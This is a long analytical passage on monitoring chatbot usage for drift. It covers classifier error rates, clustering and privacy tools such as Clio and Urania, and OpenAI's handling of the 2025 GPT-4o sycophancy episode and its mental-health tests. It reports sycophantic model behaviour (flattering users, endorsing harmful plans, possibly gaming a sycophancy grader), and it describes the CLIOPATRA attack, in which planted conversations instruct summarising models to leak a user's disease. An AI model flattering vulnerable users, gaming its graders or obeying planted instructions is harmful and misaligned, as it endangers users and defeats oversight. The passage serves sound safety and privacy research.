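The share of conversations labelled "expressing" rose from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in every country. New users don't explain the rise, because among 449 people with long histories, the share was 13.7 percentage points higher in their last three active months than in their first three.

One researcher read 100 of these conversations per country and found that few only expressed a feeling and nearly all included a request. For example, one user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. A safety assessment that tests emotional support separately from practical tasks would cover such conversations poorly, especially if it used only English. In India, 69% of expressive conversations were in English, compared with 89% of those in which the user delegated a task, though most of that gap comes from differences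 in topic.

The size of the rise is doubtful, because only 35% of the hand-checked conversations that the classifier labelled "expressing" were labelled correctly, and it found only 78% of the conversations that should have had that label. If these rates apply when the classifier labels 20% of all conversations "expressing", the label is correct for about 7% of all conversations and wrong for about 13%, and the true share is about 9%.

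The classifier would then be mislabelling about 14% of all other conversations (13 out of 91). It can't have had that error rate in the early months, when the whole category made up only a few percent of conversations. So its error rate has probably risen, perhaps because people now add more personal details to ordinary requests. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the measured share as an upper limit. A classifier's error rate can change even when its category definitions don't, so whoever runs a monitor has to re-measure its errors as the inputs change.

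The researchers can't tell whether users learned that personal details produce better answers or whether newer models encouraged users to say more. If the models encouraged this, OpenAI's updates caused some of the input drift.

### Who donated their conversations

The participants came from Clickworker, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Two thirds were men, rising to more than three quarters in India and Pakistan. The median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge that recruiting online workers probably inflated the number of conversations about earning money online, and they don't present the shares as national estimates.

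A few heavy users can also produce a large topic. Urdu–English translation accounts for about 2,100 conversations, and a quarter of the Pakistani participants donated at least 153 conversations each. Fourteen of these participants could have produced the whole topic if they used ChatGPT only for this kind of translation. An operator should therefore count the users in each cluster as well as the conversations.

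### Trends and thresholds, or uses that nobody listed

A fixed list of categories lets researchers follow trends. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated on 26 October 2026, covers July 2024 to September 2026, and other researchers can apply the same categories to their own data. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) applied them to WildChat. Writing made up 38% of Australian work conversations, close to OpenAI's global figure of 40%, but self-expression made up 41% of non-work conversations, compared with 11% globally. That gap may reflect WildChat's unusual users more than Australians in general.

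Fixed categories can also reveal small changes. OpenAI samples 100,000 messages a month. If those messages were independent, comparing two months would detect a rise in a category from 1% to about 1.13% of messages 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. But if OpenAI tracked only a broad group that made up 29% of messages, the same category would have to grow to about 1.6% for the change to be detected as reliably from the group's total.

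A company can measure a fixed category's error rate and agree in advance what to do when its share passes a limit. It can't easily do this with clusters. Health in Brazil made up 9.2% of conversations as a single topic, but 17.3% after Roy Chowdhury and Garimella combined topics with related names. Whether an alarm set at 12% went off would depend on how the clusters were grouped and named.

However, a fixed list can track only the uses that somebody has already found. Clustering can find others, but people then have to read the clusters, decide which ones matter and write definitions for them.

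### The same share with different contents

Suppose the homework company sorts its two million monthly conversations into OpenAI's 24 categories. In January, "health, fitness, beauty or self-care" makes up 2% of them, mostly pupils asking about skin care and New Year exercise plans. By June, fewer pupils are asking about exercise and more parents are asking about medicines. Unknown to the company, the assistant makes a serious error in 1% of its answers to pupils and 5% of its answers about medicines.

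| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Category's share of all conversations | 2% | 2% |
| Skin care, exercise and diet | 39,200 | 28,000 |
| Medicines | 800 | 12,000 |
| Serious errors | 432 | 880 |

Medicine questions have increased fifteenfold and serious errors have doubled, but an alarm based on the category's share would never go off. The company would also be wrong to assume that January's 1.1% error rate still applied in June, when the rate was 2.2%.

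Clustering the conversations inside the category would reveal the change. If the company sorted a sample of them into 50 clusters, conversations about medicines would amount to about one average-sized cluster in January and fill about 15 clusters by June.

### Watching the "other" category

A simple way to combine the two approaches is to give the classifier a "none of these" option, cluster the conversations that end up there each month, and raise an alarm when their number grows. Suppose "none" normally makes up 3% of a monthly sample of 100,000 conversations, and a new use adds 300 more. A comparison with the previous month would detect the rise about 97% of the time. If the classifier put half of the new conversations in existing categories, the detection rate would fall to about 49%.

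OpenAI's prompt describes "other" as something that "should be pretty rare", which encourages the model to choose a listed category even when the fit is poor. This keeps the statistics tidy but makes "other" a poor place to look for new uses. The medicine questions in the example would not appear there at all, because they fit the health category. To find them, the company would also have to re-cluster its large and high-risk categories.

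In *Agentic Clustering*, Löwe and Silcock (2026) describe a way to revise the category list itself. Six or seven language-model agents each read a random sample of texts and propose categories, and another agent merges the proposals. An auditor then tries to place texts that no agent has seen, rating each placement from 1 to 5 or answering "none". If the auditor finds a problem, another agent investigates and may recommend adding, removing, merging or splitting categories. The process normally ends once the auditor can place more than 85% of texts and the average rating in every category is at least 4.

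On seven standard collections of texts, this method's groupings matched the known categories 47% better on average than the strongest earlier method's. A homework company could repeat the audit each month and revise its taxonomy when too many conversations fit no category. But an 85% target can leave a new use among the remaining 15%, and agents that read samples may never see a rare use. If seven agents read 300 conversations each, a use that accounts for one conversation in 10,000 has only a 19% chance of appearing at all.

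### New versions and old data

If a company changes its taxonomy, it cannot track trends across the change unless it also relabels its old conversations. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that separates changes in the taxonomy from changes in the logs. Taxi sorts each step in an AI agent's logs, such as a message or a call to a piece of software, into a tree of categories. Users cannot alter a published taxonomy, and any edit creates a new version. Taxi records each log's arrival time separately from the taxonomy version, so users can sort old logs with a new taxonomy or new logs with an old one.

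Relabelling takes little compute if the system assigns steps using stored embeddings or searches for fixed phrases. If a language model checks each step against a written definition, it has to run again after every edit. Taxi can also use cheaper models that choose a definition or "none of these" without writing an explanation, but Dar still calls that part experimental.

Taxi's simplest mode assigns each new step to the nearest existing cluster, and Dar warns that an old taxonomy can impose a "stale lens" on new data. Taxi therefore produces regular reports on surprising behaviour in recent logs. Once engineers understand a fault, they can write a check that detects it if it returns.

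In the medicine example, the company would publish a second version of its taxonomy with a separate category for medicines and apply it to the conversations from January onwards. At the 2024 cost of Clio's summaries, relabelling a sample of 100,000 conversations from each of the six months would cost about $270 in total. The company can relabel conversations only if it has kept them, which its privacy rules may forbid.

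The new classifier will also make mistakes. If it catches every medicine question but wrongly includes 2% of the pupils' questions, it will count 1,584 in January and 12,560 in June, so the rise will look eightfold instead of fifteenfold. The company could use human labels from both months to estimate the errors and correct the trend.

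## ChatGPT and personal advice: a new use noticed late and a small group hard to count

A model's answers to one category of users can get worse even while that category's share of traffic holds steady. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, something it "didn't see as much even a year ago".

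### How the update passed its tests

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and of users' feedback. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, generally looked good. OpenAI then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The safety tests included questions about suicide and health but concentrated on malicious users.

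Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users in the trial preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released it even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly.

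The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Users complained almost at once. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The main suspected cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI believes that this signal and the other changes together weakened the training signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

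Restoring the earlier version did not fully solve the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version dated from late March, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. As at the Michigan hospital, people noticed the problem before any monitor did. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked staff to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or distress.

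### Input drift, a faulty model or both

The simplest explanation is a faulty model. People's messages can hardly have changed between Thursday and Sunday, but the answers did, and going back to an older model reduced the flattery. A two-sample test on that weekend's prompts would not have detected a change. The question about the café also wasn't a request for personal advice.

Input drift better explains why the fault mattered so much. Praising a bad business idea is mostly an annoyance, but agreeing with someone who believes strangers are controlling their thoughts can do serious harm. If more people were confiding in ChatGPT than a year earlier, the same fault would reach more of them. OpenAI gave no figures for this growth, so nobody outside the company can tell how fast it happened.

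This use was not entirely new. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2020 OpenAI's staff looked into Replika, an app for creating AI friends that ran on the company's technology. Some users said they needed their companions to cope with depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, asked the model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. In autumn 2024 OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. But OpenAI had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its release process. The company therefore already had reason to suspect part of the gap in coverage.

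This case is best described as a change in the model combined with growth in a use that the tests did not follow, because the two changes multiply each other's effect. In an invented example, personal advice grows from 2% to 6% of conversations, and the share of those in which the model endorses something harmful rises from 1% to 5%. Harmful endorsements then rise from 200 to 3,000 per million conversations. Growth in the use alone would have raised them to 600, and the worse model alone to 1,000, so more than half of the increase comes from the combination.

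The model may also have changed its own inputs. The updates of early 2025 made ChatGPT act more like a confidant and led people to use it more. A person who gets a warm, approving answer may well come back with something more private. An input monitor would then detect a real drift that the model itself had caused.

Monitoring inputs could still have helped months before the update. OpenAI can use its usage categories to track the growth of conversations about relationships and personal reflection, and that growth would have been a reason to write new tests. Stopping the update itself would have required a test of the model's answers.

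### OpenAI's estimates of October 2025

Personal advice in general is common enough to count easily, but the people most at risk are a much smaller group. On 27 October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated the share of users who showed signs of each of three problems. The table's last column applies those shares to the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

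| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so their shares can't be added. The two suicide figures also have different definitions. The user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

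To get these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each problem looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and analysed a sample of real traffic. Its post does not give the sample size or the classifier's error rates. OpenAI calls the figures initial estimates that may "change materially" as its definitions, measurements and users change, and warns that later figures may not be comparable.

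The rate also depends on whether one counts users or messages. If users who showed signs of psychosis or mania sent an average number of messages, about one in seven of their messages contained such a sign (0.01% of messages divided by 0.07% of users). If they sent more than average, the share was lower. Most of their messages therefore looked ordinary, and a reviewer who drew single messages at random would usually miss the signs even when the sender had shown them in other messages.

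The estimates describe signs in conversations, not diagnoses, and they don't show whether ChatGPT caused or worsened anybody's illness. Clinicians told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because between 5% and 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. That range covers everyone who might be vulnerable, so it is consistent with a much smaller share showing signs in a given week. The reporters also found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died.

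Researchers can also count cases in hospitals. *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study at one large medical centre in which 61% of the patients with "AI psychosis" were in their first episode of psychosis. This suggests that an operator couldn't find most of these people by asking users about previous psychosis. Such a study can establish that the patients were ill, but it doesn't show how many people were using chatbots in the population they came from.

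OpenAI has since reported more users but no new percentages for each group. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) put weekly users above 900 million. If 0.15% still applied, each of the two larger groups would number about 1.35 million.

### Why most flags are wrong

In a footnote, OpenAI compares its task to screening for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

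Suppose a classifier looks for a problem that affects 0.15% of users. Its sensitivity, the share of affected users it flags, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of unaffected users it leaves alone, is 99%. Among a million users:

- 1,500 are affected, and the classifier flags 1,350 of them.
- 998,500 are unaffected, and the classifier flags 9,985 of them.

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags, or about 12%, are correct. If 10% of users were affected, 91% of the same classifier's flags would be correct, so its accuracy on a balanced test set would not reveal the problem.

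Raising the threshold makes a larger share of flags correct. If specificity rose to 99.9% and sensitivity fell to 60%, about 47% of flags would be correct, but the classifier would miss 600 of the 1,500 affected users instead of 150.

Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. A mistaken flag does the user little harm if the model responds by answering more carefully, but sending parents seven false alerts for every true one could frighten families and teach teenagers to keep quiet.

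### Correcting the estimate

The share of users whom the classifier flags is a bad estimate of how many are affected. In the example it is 1.13%, more than seven times the true 0.15%. An operator who knows the error rates can correct for this, much as the hospital model's flag rate gave the share of patients with pneumonia. If *p* is the true share, the classifier will flag

*f* = *Se* × *p* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *p*)

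where *Se* is the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity. Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

With *f* = 1.1335%, this is 0.1335% / 0.89, which is 0.15%, as it should be.

A small error in the assumed specificity can badly distort the corrected estimate, because the correction subtracts one small number from another of nearly the same size. If the operator assumes a specificity of 99% but the true value is 98.9%, the classifier will flag 1.233% of users and the formula will give 0.26%, about three quarters too high. If the true specificity is 99.1%, the estimate falls to 0.04%, and at 99.2% it becomes negative.

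A mistake about sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If the classifier actually catches only 80% of affected users, the estimate will be 0.13% instead of 0.15%.

The operator would have to check about 38,000 unaffected users to measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points either way, and the final estimate could still be wrong by three quarters. Specificity can also change with the inputs, as the accuracy of the "expressing" label probably did. If many of the homework assistant's pupils start writing essays on *Hamlet*, a classifier that looks for talk of suicide may flag some of them by mistake, and just one extra false flag per 1,000 pupils would make distress seem three quarters more common.

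### How many conversations it takes to notice a rise

A company may care less about the exact size of a group than about whether it is growing. Suppose a reviewer could recognise every affected conversation without error, and the true share doubled from 0.01% to 0.02%. To detect a change between two periods 80% of the time, with false alarms 5% of the time, the operator needs about

*n* = 7.85 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

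conversations from each period, if both shares are small. Here that is roughly 240,000, of which about 24 would be affected in the first period and 48 in the second. The homework company, with two million conversations a month, has enough of them but could never read so many.

If the company used the classifier from the example and compared only the number of flags, it would need about 20 million conversations from each period to detect a doubling of the affected group, because false flags would outnumber true ones by more than 50 to 1 and vary by chance from period to period. Even with more data, the company couldn't tell from the number of flags whether the group had doubled or the false-positive rate had risen from 1% to 1.009%, since both would add the same number of flags.

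An operator who doesn't know what to look for is in a much worse position. A test on the whole stream compares some summary of all inputs, such as an average score taken from their embeddings. Suppose the affected conversations score *d* standard deviations away from the rest. If their share grows by *s*, the average for the whole stream moves by only *s* × *d* standard deviations, and detecting that takes about

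*n* = 15.7 / (*s* × *d*)²

conversations from each period. Because *s* is squared, a group a tenth as large takes 100 times as much data. For a reviewer who counts the group directly, a doubling in a group a tenth as large takes only ten times as much. The table compares the two approaches for a group whose share doubles, with *d* = 2.

| Share before doubling | Counting the group | Testing the whole stream |
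|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,300 | 39,000 |
| 0.1% | 24,000 | 3.9 million |
| 0.01% | 240,000 | 390 million |

A service as large as ChatGPT might have 390 million conversations to compare, but a test for shifts in samples that large would also flag harmless changes.

### Targeted sampling and what it misses

The usual remedy is to have reviewers read only the conversations that a classifier flags. If the classifier flags 90% of affected conversations and 1% of the others, an operator can run it on about 260,000 conversations per period and have reviewers read the roughly 2,650 flagged. They would confirm about 24 affected conversations in the first period and 47 in the second, enough to detect the doubling as reliably as before. The reviewers do about a ninetieth of the work, and false flags no longer distort the count because the reviewers remove them.

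To turn such a sample into an estimate for all traffic, the operator has to weight each part by its size:

*p* = *w*₁ × *p*₁ + *w*₂ × *p*₂

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the shares of flagged and unflagged conversations, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of each that are affected. Williams and colleagues suggest this approach, called stratified sampling, for failures too rare to appear in a random sample.

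The second term, the share of conversations that are affected but not flagged, is hard to measure. If reviewers also read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found none affected, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than one in 1,000 unflagged conversations are affected. The overall share could then be anything from about 0.009%, if the classifier missed nothing, to about 0.11%. If the missed cases grew tenfold, the number of confirmed flags would stay the same.

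These misses are unlikely to be random, because a classifier finds the kinds of conversation its designers thought of. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. A search for words about illness or despair could easily miss such a conversation, and a usage classifier or clustering tool might label it as mathematics.

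Privacy rules can also keep some conversations out of the analysis. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded Temporary Chats, which ChatGPT doesn't save to the user's history. People may choose that mode for the subjects they find hardest to discuss. Weighting the sample can't correct for a group if the sample includes none of its conversations.

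A user's purpose can also change after the first conversation. Adam Raine, a California teenager, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork. In March 2025 he began talking to it about suicide. He died in April, and his parents later sued OpenAI. A sample of his conversations from the first months would have shown a student getting help with homework.

### New tests for a use the company had recognised

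After the April episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural faults, such as sycophancy and deception, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests looked good. The company also planned an optional early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Anthropic had already developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

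The next major model came out in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a set of prompts resembling real traffic, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests on live traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may to some extent have learned to score well with the grader. The company said it was still working on ways to measure emotional dependency and distress, which were hard to develop partly because such conversations seemed to be rare.

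GPT-5 therefore reached hundreds of millions of people before those tests existed. OpenAI wrote them that autumn with help from clinicians, and ran them on both the August version of the default model and an update released on 3 October. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the share of answers that complied with its policies:

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
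| Mental health (delusions, psychosis, mania) | 27% | 93% |
| Emotional reliance | 51% | 98% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 87% | 93% |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 81% | 89% |

The August version did fairly well on the existing self-harm tests but far worse on the two uses that OpenAI had only just begun to test. OpenAI then added both new tests to the standard set for later models, which was the most direct response to drift in this case.

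The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because OpenAI built the tests around cases in which its existing models did badly, so the August version was bound to get a low score. Suppose two models each fail 10% of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. On a test made only of prompts that the first model failed, it will score 0% and the second will score 90%, although neither is better. Some of the gain is surely real, since the October version had further training for such conversations, but the table doesn't show how much.

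Other measurements avoid part of this problem. Using its own graders, OpenAI estimates that in live traffic, answers that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common in conversations about severe mental health symptoms and self-harm, and about 80% less common in those about emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared answers to difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than with GPT-4o. But they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how precisely anyone can score such answers.

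### Whether the improvements lasted

A baseline test is useful mainly because it can show when a later model gets worse, and this one soon did. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November, compared the new, more conversational default model with the October version. The share of compliant answers fell from 94.4% to 88.3% on the mental health test and from 98.6% to 94.5% on the emotional reliance test. Failures roughly doubled on the first test and almost quadrupled on the second, though OpenAI called both changes slight.

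The addendum also shows that the tests were changing. The August version scored 51% on emotional reliance in October and 69% a month later. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might evolve, so only scores from the same document are safe to compare.

Early A/B tests of GPT-5.1 Instant found slightly better answers on mental health and worse ones on emotional reliance, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI attributes the "wide error bars" to small trials and very rare failures. Suppose each version goes to 100,000 users, of whom 0.07%, or 70 people, show signs of psychosis or mania. If the old version fails 10% of them and the new one 20%, the expected number of people failed rises from 7 to 14. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect that difference only about 38% of the time. This is another reason the April 2025 user trial offered so little protection. Even if OpenAI had measured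 the right harm, the few people affected would have been hard to see among all the users who enjoyed the compliments.

In 2026 OpenAI added tests in which simulated users react to the model's answers over many turns and graders check every answer (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). These tests suit sycophancy better than single prompts do, because a delusion can grow a little with each reply.

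These tests caught another decline. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), published in August, reports that in deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, compliant answers fell from 96.7% with the previous default model to 90.1% with GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant change. The share of answers that broke the rules therefore tripled. OpenAI saw no increase in bad answers in its live experiments, released the model, and said it would investigate why the results differed. The live result is somewhat reassuring, but a small trial could easily have missed a rise in such a rare failure.

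Another reason to be careful with tests built from hard cases is that they can show that a model has a weakness but are a poor guide to how often users will meet it. Williams and colleagues compared these tests with replaying recent conversations through a new model before its release. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a type of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after a new model came out. The hard-case tests predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about as well as chance, and replaying conversations predicted it in 12.

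Replayed conversations also include new uses automatically, in roughly their current proportions, so if more people ask for personal advice, more of the replayed prompts will be requests for it. OpenAI used the method on disallowed content before it released GPT-5.5. However, the method replaces only the last answer in each conversation, so it can't show how a month of talking to a flattering model would affect someone. And without a grader or audit for sycophancy, sycophantic answers will look as good in the replay as they did in April 2025.

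Some warning signs appear only across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced short notes that a separate model writes when a user's messages suggest serious danger. ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations for a limited time. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm that unfolded over several conversations. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but OpenAI did not report how often they were written about people in no danger. If the classifier in the earlier example decided when to write them, seven notes in eight would be about such people, and the system would keep a sensitive and mistaken record of each.

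People outside the company can test the model, but they can't measure how often it fails in real use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that, apart from a few reports by OpenAI and Anthropic, little is known about how chatbots behave with hundreds of millions of people. Outside tests support part of OpenAI's account. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. An MIT group found GPT-5 much improved in simulated crises but weaker when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

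A year later, assessments of the risk to teenagers differed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that the model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six test categories for users under 18, including self-harm and emotional reliance. Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media reached that judgment in October, after the product failed in five key areas. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI compared its model with the previous one, while Common Sense Media judged whether the product was safe enough for teenagers.

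## Google's Urania: what privacy protection hides from the monitor

To notice a small group of distressed users, an operator has to look closely at the conversations those users would least want a stranger to read. Companies that analyse chatbot traffic therefore limit what their analysts can see, but these limits can also hide a new use. Anthropic's Clio relies on practical safeguards tested by experiment. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that instead protects conversations with a mathematical guarantee.

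### What differential privacy guarantees

Suppose the homework company publishes a list of the topics people discuss with its assistant. Differential privacy limits how much any one conversation can change what the company publishes. The company adds random noise when it computes the list, so the same conversations can produce slightly different lists.

Let *x* and *x*′ be two collections of conversations that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

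Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ

and the same holds with *x* and *x*′ swapped.

Epsilon (ε) limits how much including one conversation can raise the probability of any result: by a factor of at most 2.7 at ε = 1 and 148 at ε = 5. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular father's conversation is in the data. If δ is negligible, the published list can raise that to at most 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5. These are worst cases, and a real list may reveal far less.

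Delta (δ) allows a small chance of exceeding that limit. A method that published each conversation in full with probability δ would still satisfy the definition, so δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of conversations.

### How Urania writes a summary

Like Clio, Urania has a language model summarise each conversation and turns the summary into an embedding. It then works in four steps:

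1. A private version of k-means adds noise to the clustering, so that no single conversation can move the cluster centres much. Each conversation joins the nearest centre.
2. Urania adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters that fall below a threshold.
3. A language model reads a sample of each cluster's conversations and picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise and keeps the most frequent.
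4. A language model names and describes the cluster using only those keywords.

The last step can't weaken the privacy guarantee, because anything calculated only from a differentially private result has the same protection. The total ε is the sum of the ε values of the other steps.

Urania's summaries can be only as specific as its keywords. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian. A Clio-like pipeline filed this under "Russian Language Support and Communication", and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A keyword list drawn from old public conversations would produce similarly imprecise summaries of a new use, so one version of Urania adds words from current conversations.

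### What the noise cost

Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified copy of Clio on a public collection of chatbot conversations. The table shows how many of the copy's topics Urania preserved. The total ε includes 1 for the cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | Unlimited | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
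| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to 300 at the high setting. Between the very low and low settings, Urania lost only 11% of its summaries but 36% of its topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes some types of conversation, but they couldn't tell which, and this is a serious gap for a safety monitor.

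A language model compared pairs of summaries and chose Urania's 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems' summaries averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored them separately.

In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) tested privacy with 100 invented conversations, one of them about a sensitive medical matter. They ran each pipeline 200 times, leaving the sensitive conversation out of half the runs, and tried to tell from the summaries whether it had been included. The AUROC was 0.53 for Urania at ε = 21 and 0.58 for the Clio-like pipeline, where 0.5 is guessing. They present this as evidence that Urania's protection is significantly stronger. But with 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of each figure is about 0.04, so the test hardly separates the two systems. Urania's privacy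 proof is a better argument for it, although at ε = 21 the proof allows the inclusion of one conversation to change the probability of a given output by a factor of 1.3 billion.

### Clio's four layers

Tamkin and colleagues thought formal privacy guarantees were difficult to apply to rich descriptions of conversations, so they combined four safeguards in Clio. The model that summarises each conversation is instructed to leave out private details. Clio then drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations. The model that describes each remaining cluster is also instructed to leave out private details. Another model audits these descriptions and removes any that still contain them.

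Tamkin and colleagues checked these layers on 5,000 conversations. The auditing model found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditing model was 98% accurate on a separate set of 1,237 examples.

A minimum cluster size doesn't guarantee privacy. In an example from Anthropic, 70% of the conversations in a cluster of 100 show "low" frustration and 29% show "medium". Even if Clio suppresses the "high" category, a reader can work out that it contains one conversation. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person, group or organisation.

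### An attack through planted conversations

*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of Clio. The attacker knows a user's age, gender and at least one symptom, and wants to learn the user's disease. If the minimum cluster size is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that resemble the target's and contain instructions for Clio's models to reveal the disease. The cluster reaches 50 only if the target's conversation joins it, so if Clio publishes the cluster, the attacker knows that the target's conversation is in it.

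The researchers hid invented medical conversations among 1,000 real ones. When Clio ran on Claude models, the attack identified the disease for 39% of targets, compared with 22% for guesses based on the known facts. A cautious version of the attack answered for 17% of targets but was always right. In tests across four families of models, the attack extracted a disease from 163 cluster descriptions, and Clio's auditor rejected none of them.

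The attack was much less effective on larger datasets. With five known symptoms, the cautious version succeeded against 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations but only 2% among 100,000.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers that it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it reported that specialists at Imperial College London had spent two weeks trying and failing to identify users from its published clusters. It also argued that planting conversations is impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know when Anthropic was collecting the sample, and the planted conversations would have to be selected at random and then pass human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test an attacker who plants conversations, and that outside researchers or their acquaintances might know a study's design.

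Random sampling is Anthropic's best defence here. If a study reads one conversation in 1,000, an attacker has to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's conversation still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being included. But an operator looking for rare uses may need to analyse all its traffic, which would remove this protection.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked Urania. With Claude models, the attacker answered correctly 48% of the time at ε = 25 and 65% at ε = 50, compared with 100% against Clio. They chose these values of ε for comparison and consider the protection they give too weak for real use. Knop and Liu's statement that Urania's guarantee makes it impossible for the language model to reveal sensitive data is too strong for such high values of ε, especially since the keyword list in this test consisted of the possible diseases.

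### A new group of 20, 200 or 2,000 people

Suppose parents start asking the homework assistant about insulin doses. A fixed minimum hides any group below it, whatever the group's size. OpenAI's minimum of 100 users for published results would hide a group of 20, and Anthropic's reported target of 1,000 would also hide a group of 200. Anthropic merges some undersized clusters, so the insulin questions might reappear within a vaguer topic.

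Minimum cluster sizes remove many topics but little traffic. Mehta's *CanaryBench* (2026) planted secret strings, such as email addresses, in 3,000 invented conversations. Summaries that quoted conversations leaked a secret in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained one. Requiring at least 25 conversations per cluster, along with automatic redaction, stopped every leak but cut published clusters from 54 to 32. The missing clusters contained only about 7% of the planted secrets, so they probably held a similarly small share of the conversations.

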